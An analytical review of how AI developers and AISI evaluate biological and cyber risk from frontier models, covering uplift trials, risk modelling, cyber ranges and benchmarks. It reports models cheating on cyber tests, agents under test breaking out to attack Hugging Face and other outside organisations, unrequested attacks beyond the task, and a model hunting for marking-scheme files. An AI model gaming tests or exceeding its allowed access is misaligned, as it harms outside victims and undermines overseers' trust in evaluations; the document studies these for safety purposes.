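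Only the radiological part met every criterion. Amazon then retrained the model and strengthened its filters, and the researchers report that it no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested. The biological part showed the least uplift, but the specialists found expert-level instruction in all four parts, with shares from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry. A model can evidently give expert-level instruction without materially improving a novice's plan, so a test that grades only the model's answers may exaggerate the danger.

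The scoring guidelines sensibly had specialists judge each step of a plan as if the earlier ones had succeeded, and then judge the whole plan separately.

The choice of comparison is less convincing. The researchers define uplift as what a model adds to publicly available tools, but they gave the comparison group only a conventional search engine. By 2026 a real attacker could also have used older AI models, so the study may overstate what the tested model adds.

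The bar for a plan "likely enough to work" also varies greatly, because the researchers based it on records of past plots. Attackers had used an agent in 3 of 42 radiological plots, so the bar for delivering a radiological weapon was 7%. The radiological plans scored 23%, which would have failed the 55% bar for a chemical weapon. This doesn't explain away the radiological result, since the separate uplift test also singled out that part. But passes and fails on this criterion aren't comparable across the four.

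The findings also apply only to the attacker in the threat model, so they do not cover trained scientists like those in the five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026.

### How much developers disclose

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed how well twelve companies' published safety policies describe this kind of work. They scored each policy against 65 weighted criteria, from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary). One or two researchers made the initial judgements, and two others reviewed all the scores. Overall scores in December 2025 ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

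Risk modelling, their term for working out step by step how a danger could become a harm, scored lower still at most companies. Publishing the models, with dangerous details removed, counted for 40% of this mark, the method for another 40% and outside review for 20%. Magic and Naver scored 4%, Microsoft 5%, Google DeepMind 13%, OpenAI 18%, Anthropic 29%, xAI 31% and Meta 41%. A company that copied the best practice on every point would have scored only 49%.

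Meta did best because it described specific scenarios and committed to mapping the causes of each catastrophic outcome. xAI published a five-step account of how AI could contribute to a biological or chemical weapon. No company published estimates of how severe and probable its scenarios were. None scored above 10% for committing to revise its threat models when red teams find something new, although such findings are among the best reasons to revise them.

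These scores measure written commitments, so a company could score badly despite careful private analysis or score well while ignoring its own policy. The assessors also have a stake in the subject because they work at SaferAI, a non-profit that develops quantitative risk models and helped write the policy of G42, one of the twelve companies. Their preference for structured methods is therefore unsurprising. The scores also predate the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026.

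Still, the low marks fit the state of the field. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a September 2026 workshop paper, lists only a few publications as the foundation for modelling AI-enabled risks.

### Publishing and secrecy

Murray and colleagues argue that publishing detailed estimates lets experts find exactly where they disagree. An outsider might accept a company's list of steps but think the company has chosen the wrong bottleneck, and can only say so after seeing the estimates. Publication also lets smaller developers reuse the work and makes it harder for a company to quietly change its assumptions after an inconvenient test result.

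The case for secrecy is that an attacker could use a good threat model to decide what to work on, because it identifies the step that defeats most attackers and the kind of help that would get them past it. It may also reveal which requests the developer watches most closely.

This objection is weaker for cyberattacks. ATT&CK already publicly describes the techniques, and defenders who learn of a bottleneck can often reinforce it quickly. In biology, knowing about a specific obstacle might help an attacker for years, so developers have good reason to keep these details private.

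A published threat model can include the type of attacker, the harm, the broad stages, the comparison and the decision rule without revealing much that would help an attacker. Gupta and colleagues published their scoring rules and thresholds but not the participants' plans. For the details that stay secret, the public has to rely on qualified outsiders who can see the full threat model. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on that kind of review. None scored more than 50%, and five scored zero.

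## Estimating the added risk in numbers

Analysts can estimate the risk an AI model adds by putting a number on each part of a threat model. In the simplest version, the expected yearly harm is the number of attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the loss from each success. Analysts calculate this with and without the AI model, and the difference is the added risk.

### A ransomware example

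This example uses invented figures for ransomware attacks on small and mid-sized firms. Without the new model, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed and each success costs the victim £200,000. The expected result is 50 successful attacks and a loss of £10m a year. With the model, criminals make 1,500 attempts and 8% succeed, so the expected result rises to 120 successful attacks and a loss of £24m. The model therefore adds £14m a year to the expected loss.

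The extra attempts alone would have added £5m, and the better success rate alone £6m. The remaining £3m arises because the better success rate also applies to the extra attempts.

Nobody would know these figures exactly, so suppose that with the model there could be 1,000 to 2,000 attempts and a success rate of 5% to 12%.

| Case | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
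|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 1,000 | 5% | £200,000 | £10m |
| With the model, central estimate | 1,500 | 8% | £200,000 | £24m |
| With the model, lowest | 1,000 | 5% | £200,000 | £10m |
| With the model, highest | 2,000 | 12% | £200,000 | £48m |

The model might add anywhere from nothing to £38m a year. Both extremes are unlikely, because each requires two factors to reach the ends of their ranges together. Analysts can estimate how unlikely with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each factor, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. If every value in each range is equally likely and the two factors vary independently, about 90% of the results lie between £14m and £40m. In practice the factors probably aren't independent, because a higher success rate would attract more criminals. This dependence would make the extremes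 more likely.

The estimate also depends on what the new model is compared with. If criminals using models that are already public would cause £20m of losses, the new model's marginal risk is £4m, not £14m.

### From test scores to estimates

The December 2025 paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* turns this arithmetic into a procedure. The researchers first choose scenarios. Their lists of attackers, targets and methods allow 560 combinations, so they keep a small set that is realistic, reflects past attacks and covers the main ways AI could help. They then split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker, because a model could attract newcomers as well as speed up existing criminals.

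Next, the researchers use incident reports and historical rates to estimate a baseline in which AI gives attackers no meaningful help, and a specialist reviews it. To check that reviewers were not approving the figures without scrutiny, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three. This is reassuring, but they tested only one expert.

Estimating what AI changes is harder. The researchers have no direct measurements, so they use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each task, they ask experts to suppose that it is the hardest one a model can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times in ten. The experts then estimate how likely a criminal group with full use of that model would be to complete a particular step of the attack. Their answers give a curve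 relating benchmark performance to the chance of success. When a new model comes out, analysts can use the curve to estimate its effect without consulting the experts again.

This link is probably the weakest part of the method. Murray and colleagues applied the method to cyberattacks using two benchmarks, Cybench (40 security puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). Neither tests the ability to deceive people, although several of the scenarios involve deceptive emails. The experts had to guess at this and other abilities from skill at puzzles and software flaws.

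### Questioning experts with the IDEA protocol

The researchers collect these judgements using the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate), a version of the Delphi method, which is a long-established way of questioning a panel in rounds. Each expert first studies the evidence and makes estimates alone. The experts then compare their figures and reasons in a group discussion, and each privately revises their estimates. The researchers combine the revised figures without requiring the panel to agree.

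For every number, each expert gives four answers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the two limits. For example, an expert might say that a step succeeds between 5% and 15% of the time, most likely 8%, and be 80% confident in that range. Experts tend to be overconfident when asked for a range, and asking for all four answers is meant to reduce this.

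The researchers fit probability distributions to each expert's answers. Each round of the simulation picks one expert at random, draws all the factors from that person's distributions and multiplies them. Drawing from one expert at a time avoids mixing one person's view of how many attackers there are with another's view of how skilled they are. The spread of the results reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement among experts.

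This takes a lot of work. A single ransomware scenario had ten factors with five tasks each, so every expert faced up to 50 sets of estimates in each of two rounds. To save some effort, the researchers left out steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI, since a model could hardly improve them.

### The nine cyber scenarios

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small firm by an OC3 criminal group. For the other eight, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented specialists, and one human expert checked its estimates for implausible values.

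With AI capabilities as of October 2025, expected losses rose above the baseline in seven scenarios. The largest proportional rise was in phishing by amateurs, where the simulated experts thought AI already helped to research victims and write personalised messages. No single factor drove the increases across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts expected that police attention and a lack of infrastructure would limit how many attempts criminals made.

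Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the falls are also partly a product of the method, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which cut out some of the most expensive possibilities and lowered the average.

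In the ransomware scenario, the human experts estimated a much larger increase in total risk than the language model did, in places more than ten times as large. Their estimates of the chance of completing each step were close, differing by 6% on average and 15% at most. The larger differences were in quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, where the language model's figures were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if three quantities are each 54% lower, the total is about a tenth as large.

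Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the people did, but that may only be because one language model played all of them. They sometimes estimated less risk from a more capable AI, which makes little sense because it could do everything the less capable one could. The people also gave some odd estimates. One person's figure was a third of the no-AI baseline, and another's was the same for every level of AI ability. If the language model also estimated quantities cautiously in the other eight scenarios, the totals for those scenarios are too low.

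Murray and colleagues call their results "illustrative" and warn against reading them as a forecast. The calculations leave out any new defences that companies adopt in response, and assume that attackers can use all of a model's dangerous abilities because no safeguards stop them. The researchers suggest adding a factor for the chance that attackers get past the safeguards. In the invented example, if only a quarter of otherwise similar groups could do so, the added loss would fall from £14m to £3.5m a year.

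### Forecasts of biological risk

Analysts of biological risk have far fewer incidents to calculate a baseline from, so they rely even more on judgement. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The survey asked them to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached various levels of ability.

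The median expert put the annual chance of such an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. If those chances stayed constant, the probability of at least one such epidemic in a decade would be about 3% in the first case and 14% in the second.

The experts also thought that precautions could remove most of the added risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25%, but it dropped to 0.4% with strong safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders. The safeguards included a rule that the most advanced models must not be open-weight, so the 0.4% estimate doesn't apply if anyone can download such a model.

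The forecasters were less accurate about when these abilities would arrive. Most expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

A later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, covered 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, so even the middle half of the estimates spanned a factor of 200. The definition also included laboratory accidents, and outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage with fewer deaths, so 0.3% is not an estimate of the chance of an attack alone.

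In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) used a calculation closer to the cyber models. He considered only epidemics started by a lone attacker or a group of up to five, and multiplied factors starting with the number of people who have the skill and intent and ending with the number who would die. He assumed that AI would enable an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and would also help attackers plan. The yearly chance of such an epidemic then rose from 0.15% to 1.0%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the higher figure. Expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, but these are averages, and in nearly all years nobody would die from such an epidemic.

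Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and made their own estimates. Their median chance rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, close to Righetti's result. But they were judging a model he had already built, so their agreement is weaker support than a separate calculation would have been.

### The objection about false precision

A figure such as 0.3% is the middle of a set of guesses, not a measurement. *A Methodology* and the biological studies use careful procedures, but these cannot supply missing facts. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that research on the subject was at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in its methods and openness. Righetti notes that experts using similar models have reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism. Some specialists in terrorism risk therefore recommend "semi-quantitative" analysis, which combines rough numbers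 with a written account of the threat.

The usual reply is that people who avoid numbers still make estimates. A manager who approves a release because the added risk is "not significant" has judged its size, but nobody can tell what evidence would prove the manager wrong. If a published calculation predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses stay the same, its makers know it needs fixing. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* makes this argument and points to aviation, where US regulators limit failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to fewer than one per billion flight hours.

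The reply is a good reason to publish estimates, but it doesn't show that they are precise enough to decide whether to release a model. Aircraft engineers can study a long record of flights and test parts that don't change their behaviour to defeat an inspection. Righetti values the roughly 12,000 extra expected deaths a year at about $100 billion, which he says would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But his 90% range for total expected deaths with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000, so the same calculation could put a model well below that limit or far above it.

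For now, these calculations are mainly useful for finding which assumption matters most. In the ransomware scenario, for example, the estimates diverged on questions such as how many criminals would join in, so better data on that would probably settle more than another study of how well AI writes malicious code.

### Data that could calibrate the estimates

For cyberattacks, analysts most need records of failed attacks. Criminals rarely publicise these, and victims often keep quiet even about attacks that succeed, so analysts largely have to guess the chance of success at each step. Security companies and firms that face huge numbers of attacks, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, could supply some of the missing data. They could also test one of the ransomware calculations, which implies that once AI can reliably solve the BountyBench tasks, each group will launch substantially more attacks,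 enough for companies that track attackers to notice.

Even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to AI, because models, defences and criminal habits all change at once. Controlled uplift trials avoid much of this problem because both groups work under the same conditions. The hope is to publish the methodology's predictions before such trials begin, so that the estimates can't be adjusted afterwards to fit the results.

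Trials matter even more in biology, because major outbreaks are too rare to show whether an estimate was right. Parry and colleagues carried out the best check so far. They asked their 77 forecasters what percentage of novices in a laboratory trial would complete three basic tasks with the help of mid-2025 AI models, before the results were known. The median forecast was 27%, but the actual figure was 5%, slightly below the 7% for novices who had only the internet. The superforecasters came closest, at 16%, and the virologists were furthest off, at 40%. The groups were small, so the size of the gaps is uncertain, but the ranking held in more than 75% of random resamples of the forecasts. Forecasters had underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test, but they overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the laboratory. Raising or lowering every estimate to correct one error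 would therefore make the other worse.

Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates converged. The forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not explain all of that convergence.

The survey also found that the forecasters' median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with newer AI models and only 5% succeeded without AI. They didn't expect this to happen soon. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% in a 2026 repeat of the study and 11% in 2030.

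## Testing what a model can do in a cyberattack

Murray and colleagues had to estimate the risk of whole ransomware attacks from scores on security puzzles and tasks involving single software flaws. A test on a simulated network gives more direct evidence, because the model has to connect the steps of an attack itself. But realistic tests take months to build, and in 2026 several of them harmed organisations not involved in the testing.

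### From written questions to simulated networks

The cheapest test is a set of written questions with known answers, such as what a piece of code does or how a type of attack works. A high score shows that the model can recall facts an attacker could use, but not that it can act on them. The questions and answers may also be in the model's training data.

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a small target system and retrieve hidden text, the flag. AISI grades its challenges from "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, to "expert". According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores rose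 from 27% for the company's August 2025 model to 76% for its November 2025 model.

*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) criticises these puzzles as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing the monitoring that a real intruder would face. The puzzles also come with the assurance that a solution exists, which a real intruder doesn't have.

Testers can avoid that problem by giving the model software that people actually use and asking it to find flaws nobody has reported. The security testing company Irregular did this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile systems, which the older GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the software makers. Similar findings led OpenAI to class Astra as "Critical", the top level of cyber danger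 in its safety policy.

Finding a previously unknown flaw in a program is strong evidence of skill, because the model can't have memorised the answer. A failure is harder to interpret. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in a program, so when a model finds none, the model may be weak or the program may be sound. Finding a flaw is also only one step of an attack.

On a cyber range, the model has to complete many steps across several machines, using what it learns at each step to plan the next. Ranges are the most realistic of these tests, but they are expensive, so testers have few of them and each represents only one kind of organisation. They also test only what the model can do alone. A model that gets stuck halfway could still help a criminal who knows how to get past that point, and testers could find this out only through an uplift study with human participants.

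### How the settings change the score

A model can pass or fail the same test depending on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out its full ability. They have to decide which tools it gets, how much computing power it can use, how many attempts it has and whether its safeguards are on.

Without tools, a model can only describe an attack. Testers therefore connect it to a computer that has standard security software. A program called a scaffold passes the result of each command back to the model. A better scaffold can also help the model keep track of a long task.

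Testers usually measure the computing budget in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing budget added roughly the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no plateau. AISI and Irregular likewise concluded, in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, that testers need large budgets to understand recent models.

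The number of attempts matters because an attacker may need only one success. If a model succeeds in 30% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five. A real attacker may not get five attempts at the same company, since a clumsy failure could alert it, but the attacker could try five different companies instead.

If the safeguards are off during a test, the score measures what someone could do after bypassing them or stealing the model, not what an ordinary customer could do.

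Setting any of these too low makes a dangerous model look safe. If a developer stops each attempt after an hour but an attacker will wait a day, the developer may approve a release because the model failed at a task it would complete for the attacker. Fixed, modest settings are still useful for comparing models over time, as long as nobody treats the results as the most a model can do.

Scores can also be too high if a model reaches the goal by breaking the rules of the test. AISI found that every model it examined tried to cheat on its cyber tests at least sometimes. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 12.6%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Testers therefore have to read the record of what a model did before they count a success.

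### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company's network. The range has about 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The model starts inside the network without login details and has to reach a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and ends when the model copies out sensitive data. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

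AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the first results that include a complete attack. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, finished the range in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

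OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that it completed the full attack in two of ten attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported three in ten for GPT-5.5, without explaining the change, and six in ten for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

| Model | AISI's report | Complete attacks | 95% interval for the success rate |
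|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |

The last column, calculated here by the Wilson method, gives the range of true success rates that fit each result reasonably well. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Three successes could come from a model that succeeds one time in nine or from one that succeeds more than half the time. The jump from three to six could also be luck. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45%, their scores would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. AISI would need about 80 attempts to estimate a 30% rate to within ten percentage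 points either way.

The average number of steps is better evidence of improvement because it includes failed attempts. Mythos Preview averaged six more steps than Opus 4.6, so it got further into the attack, although the steps are not equally hard. Ten attempts were enough to show that a model can complete the attack, since that takes only one success.

Mythos Preview attacked a small, weakly defended network to which it already had access. AISI acknowledged these limits and said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

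### Industrial equipment and active defenders

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment such as pumps or turbines. It has only seven steps, but the first version of Mythos Preview could not complete it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 failed too. The newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

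AISI noted that Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary office computing parts of the range, so the result gave little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. The early failures therefore didn't show that such equipment was safe. The later success doesn't show that a model could shut down a real plant either, since plants differ from one another and have physical safety systems and staff.

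Neither range had active defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Real defenders can disconnect a machine or cancel a stolen password partway through an attack. Suppose each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones had an independent 5% chance of alerting someone who then stopped the attack. Only 19% of attacks would get through all 32 steps unnoticed, and a model that otherwise succeeded 60% of the time would succeed about 12% of the time.

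A model told to avoid detection might act more quietly, and defenders often miss alerts or respond too late. A useful test with defenders therefore has to record whether the attack succeeded, when the defenders noticed it, and how far it had got by then.

### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, is better protected. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with help from the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security. The designers did not deliberately include a route for attackers. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had taken administrative control of the research part of the network.

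Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. An unrelated technical fault cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. This result is much clearer than those from The Last Ones, because 12 successes in 12 attempts give an interval of 76% to 100% for the success rate.

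Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both costs fall within the roughly $1,000 budget that defines an OC1 operation, the amateur grade on the scale that Murray and colleagues use. But an amateur could not simply buy this result, because AISI tested the models with their safeguards disabled.

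AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models formed hypotheses about unfamiliar defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. For this reason AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it measured, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes it calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

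The range may also have been easier to attack than a real network. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, so the test doesn't show that they could have broken in from outside. The range had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. AISI had switched off one standard Windows protection for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates. The network was small and, unlike most companies' networks, used no cloud services.

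However, real networks have old equipment, forgotten accounts and staff who make mistakes. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought Zero Energy might be more secure than many of them. Haigh said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. That seems a fair reading. The test supports concern about companies with nobody watching their alerts, but it does not show how the models would fare against active defenders.

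AISI plans to test the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. It also intends to test other companies' models.

Restricting access to the strongest models delays the spread of these abilities, but perhaps not for long. AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Haigh expects open-weight models to reach Astra's level during 2027.

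### How fast the abilities are growing

AISI tracks progress with a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The estimate comes from short, separate tasks rather than the cyber ranges, and it applies to a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task.

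In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The horizon would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. AISI then found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends, but it could not tell whether they marked a new, faster one.

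Part of the difficulty is that the test had too few long tasks. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI could not tell where it would begin to fail. AISI had also timed human experts on little more than a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. The trend before Mythos Preview did not depend on any single model, since the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out. AISI also calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's separate tests of software engineering.

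The computing budget has a larger effect. In a later analysis that included newer models, AISI found a doubling time of 67 to 91 days with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 40 to 50 days with 50 million, The Decoder reports. Newer models make better use of a large budget, so tests with a small one understate their advantage. If the horizon kept doubling every 40 days for a year, it would grow more than 500-fold, compared with about 16-fold at 91 days. Neither figure is a sound basis for planning. The evidence supports a doubling time of months rather than years for tasks of this kind, but it is a much weaker guide to how soon a model could defeat a defended network.

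### When a test does real damage

A model under test with its safeguards off can harm people outside the test if it reaches the internet. This happened repeatedly in 2026.

In the most serious known case, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test in July broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI (2026) deactivated the research prototype involved and gave outside investigators access. It also paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

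On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that malicious software from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic mainly blamed mistakes in how the tests were set up and run. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

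AISI had its own incident while comparing an old range with a new one in 122 runs with seven models. It had allowed internet access so that the models could look for tools as a real attacker would. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, some of them directed at real people and organisations. AISI published an incident report in August, announced security changes on 1 October and released an analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour on 23 October. It ran Zero Energy without internet access, which is safer but less realistic. OpenAI disclosed a separate incident in which its models reached the internet during tests that Irregular had meant to isolate.

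Google and Meta have also disclosed cases. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts roughly 30 disclosures by the four companies between July and October, covering both training and testing. About half involved an outside party, such as an Australian government health portal. The article says Google took about four months to confirm a breach in May by its Gemini model, but gives no comparable detail for Meta. By his own tally, the article's author puts the true number of incidents above 80, but he co-founded Mitiga, a security company that sells protection against them.

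AISI has since measured this behaviour in simulations. In September, it tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The model carried out unrequested attacks on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The rate applies to those simulations, not to ordinary use. But the model may well exceed its instructions in a cyber test, so the network around it has to be built on that assumption.

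On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for such incidents. The National Law Review sets them out in five stages. To prepare, operators should limit each agent's access to what its task requires, rehearse their response and have senior leaders accept the risk before a run starts. To detect problems, they should monitor the agents and the systems around them, and test and protect the monitors. When something goes wrong, they should preserve the evidence, shut down the affected agents and pause similar ones. They should restart only after checking that containment works. Finally, they should tell the affected parties, notify the government and share what they can with the public.

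The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train and test advanced agents. According to the TechRadar article, none of the outside victims it lists was doing either when an agent reached it, so the practices offer them little help protecting themselves. The article also criticises slow disclosure, including a case where OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach. The agencies want operators to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, which could give companies a reason to follow them even though no law requires it.

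## Testing what a model adds to biological work

Biological tests have to stop short of an attack. Testers instead ask models factual questions, describe failed experiments for models to diagnose, set design tasks on a computer, and compare how beginners do harmless work in a real laboratory with and without AI. Each kind of test is closer than the last to what an attacker would have to do, but the laboratory studies, which are the most realistic, have produced the least evidence.

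### Questions and computer-based tasks

Models look most impressive on the question tests, many of which come from SecureBio. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, a developer of open-weight models, gives a recent example. Reflection ran four of these tests on Beam and compared its scores with those of human specialists.

| Test | What it asks about | Beam's score | Experts' score |
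|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting | 48.5% | 33% |
| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems, answered in writing | 37.9% | 14% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (text questions only) | Laboratory methods and troubleshooting in virology | 52% | 21% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with human pathogens | 61% | 31% |

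Other open-weight models also beat the experts. Reflection tested 13 open-weight models, and Beam came eighth on the first two tests. On the last test, all 13 beat the expert score and Beam came first, but its first place means little because the top five models were within one percentage point of each other and the test had only 100 questions.

The experts' scores look surprisingly low, given that most of these tests matched questions to their specialities. The marking explains much of this. In three of the four tests, each question lists several statements, and a candidate must pick every true one and no false ones. If a question has six statements, someone who judges each one correctly 77% of the time, independently, gets the whole question right only 21% of the time. Someone who is right 90% of the time scores 53%, so a model can more than double the experts' score without knowing twice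 as much.

These tests also become less useful as models improve. In the RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. They found that many tasks are no longer informative, but some harder ones still are, and recent models have improved mostly on those. They think the harder tasks are relevant to real danger, but their reasons are theoretical.

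In a computer-based task, the model has to produce a piece of work instead of an answer. On one DNA design task, Beam passed 23 of the 28 attempts it completed. Software checked the designs, so a pass doesn't mean that a design would work in a laboratory. The task also covered only ten targets. During testing, Beam searched its test environment for files that might reveal the marking scheme. It found nothing useful, but testers have to watch for this behaviour in biological tests as well as cyber tests.

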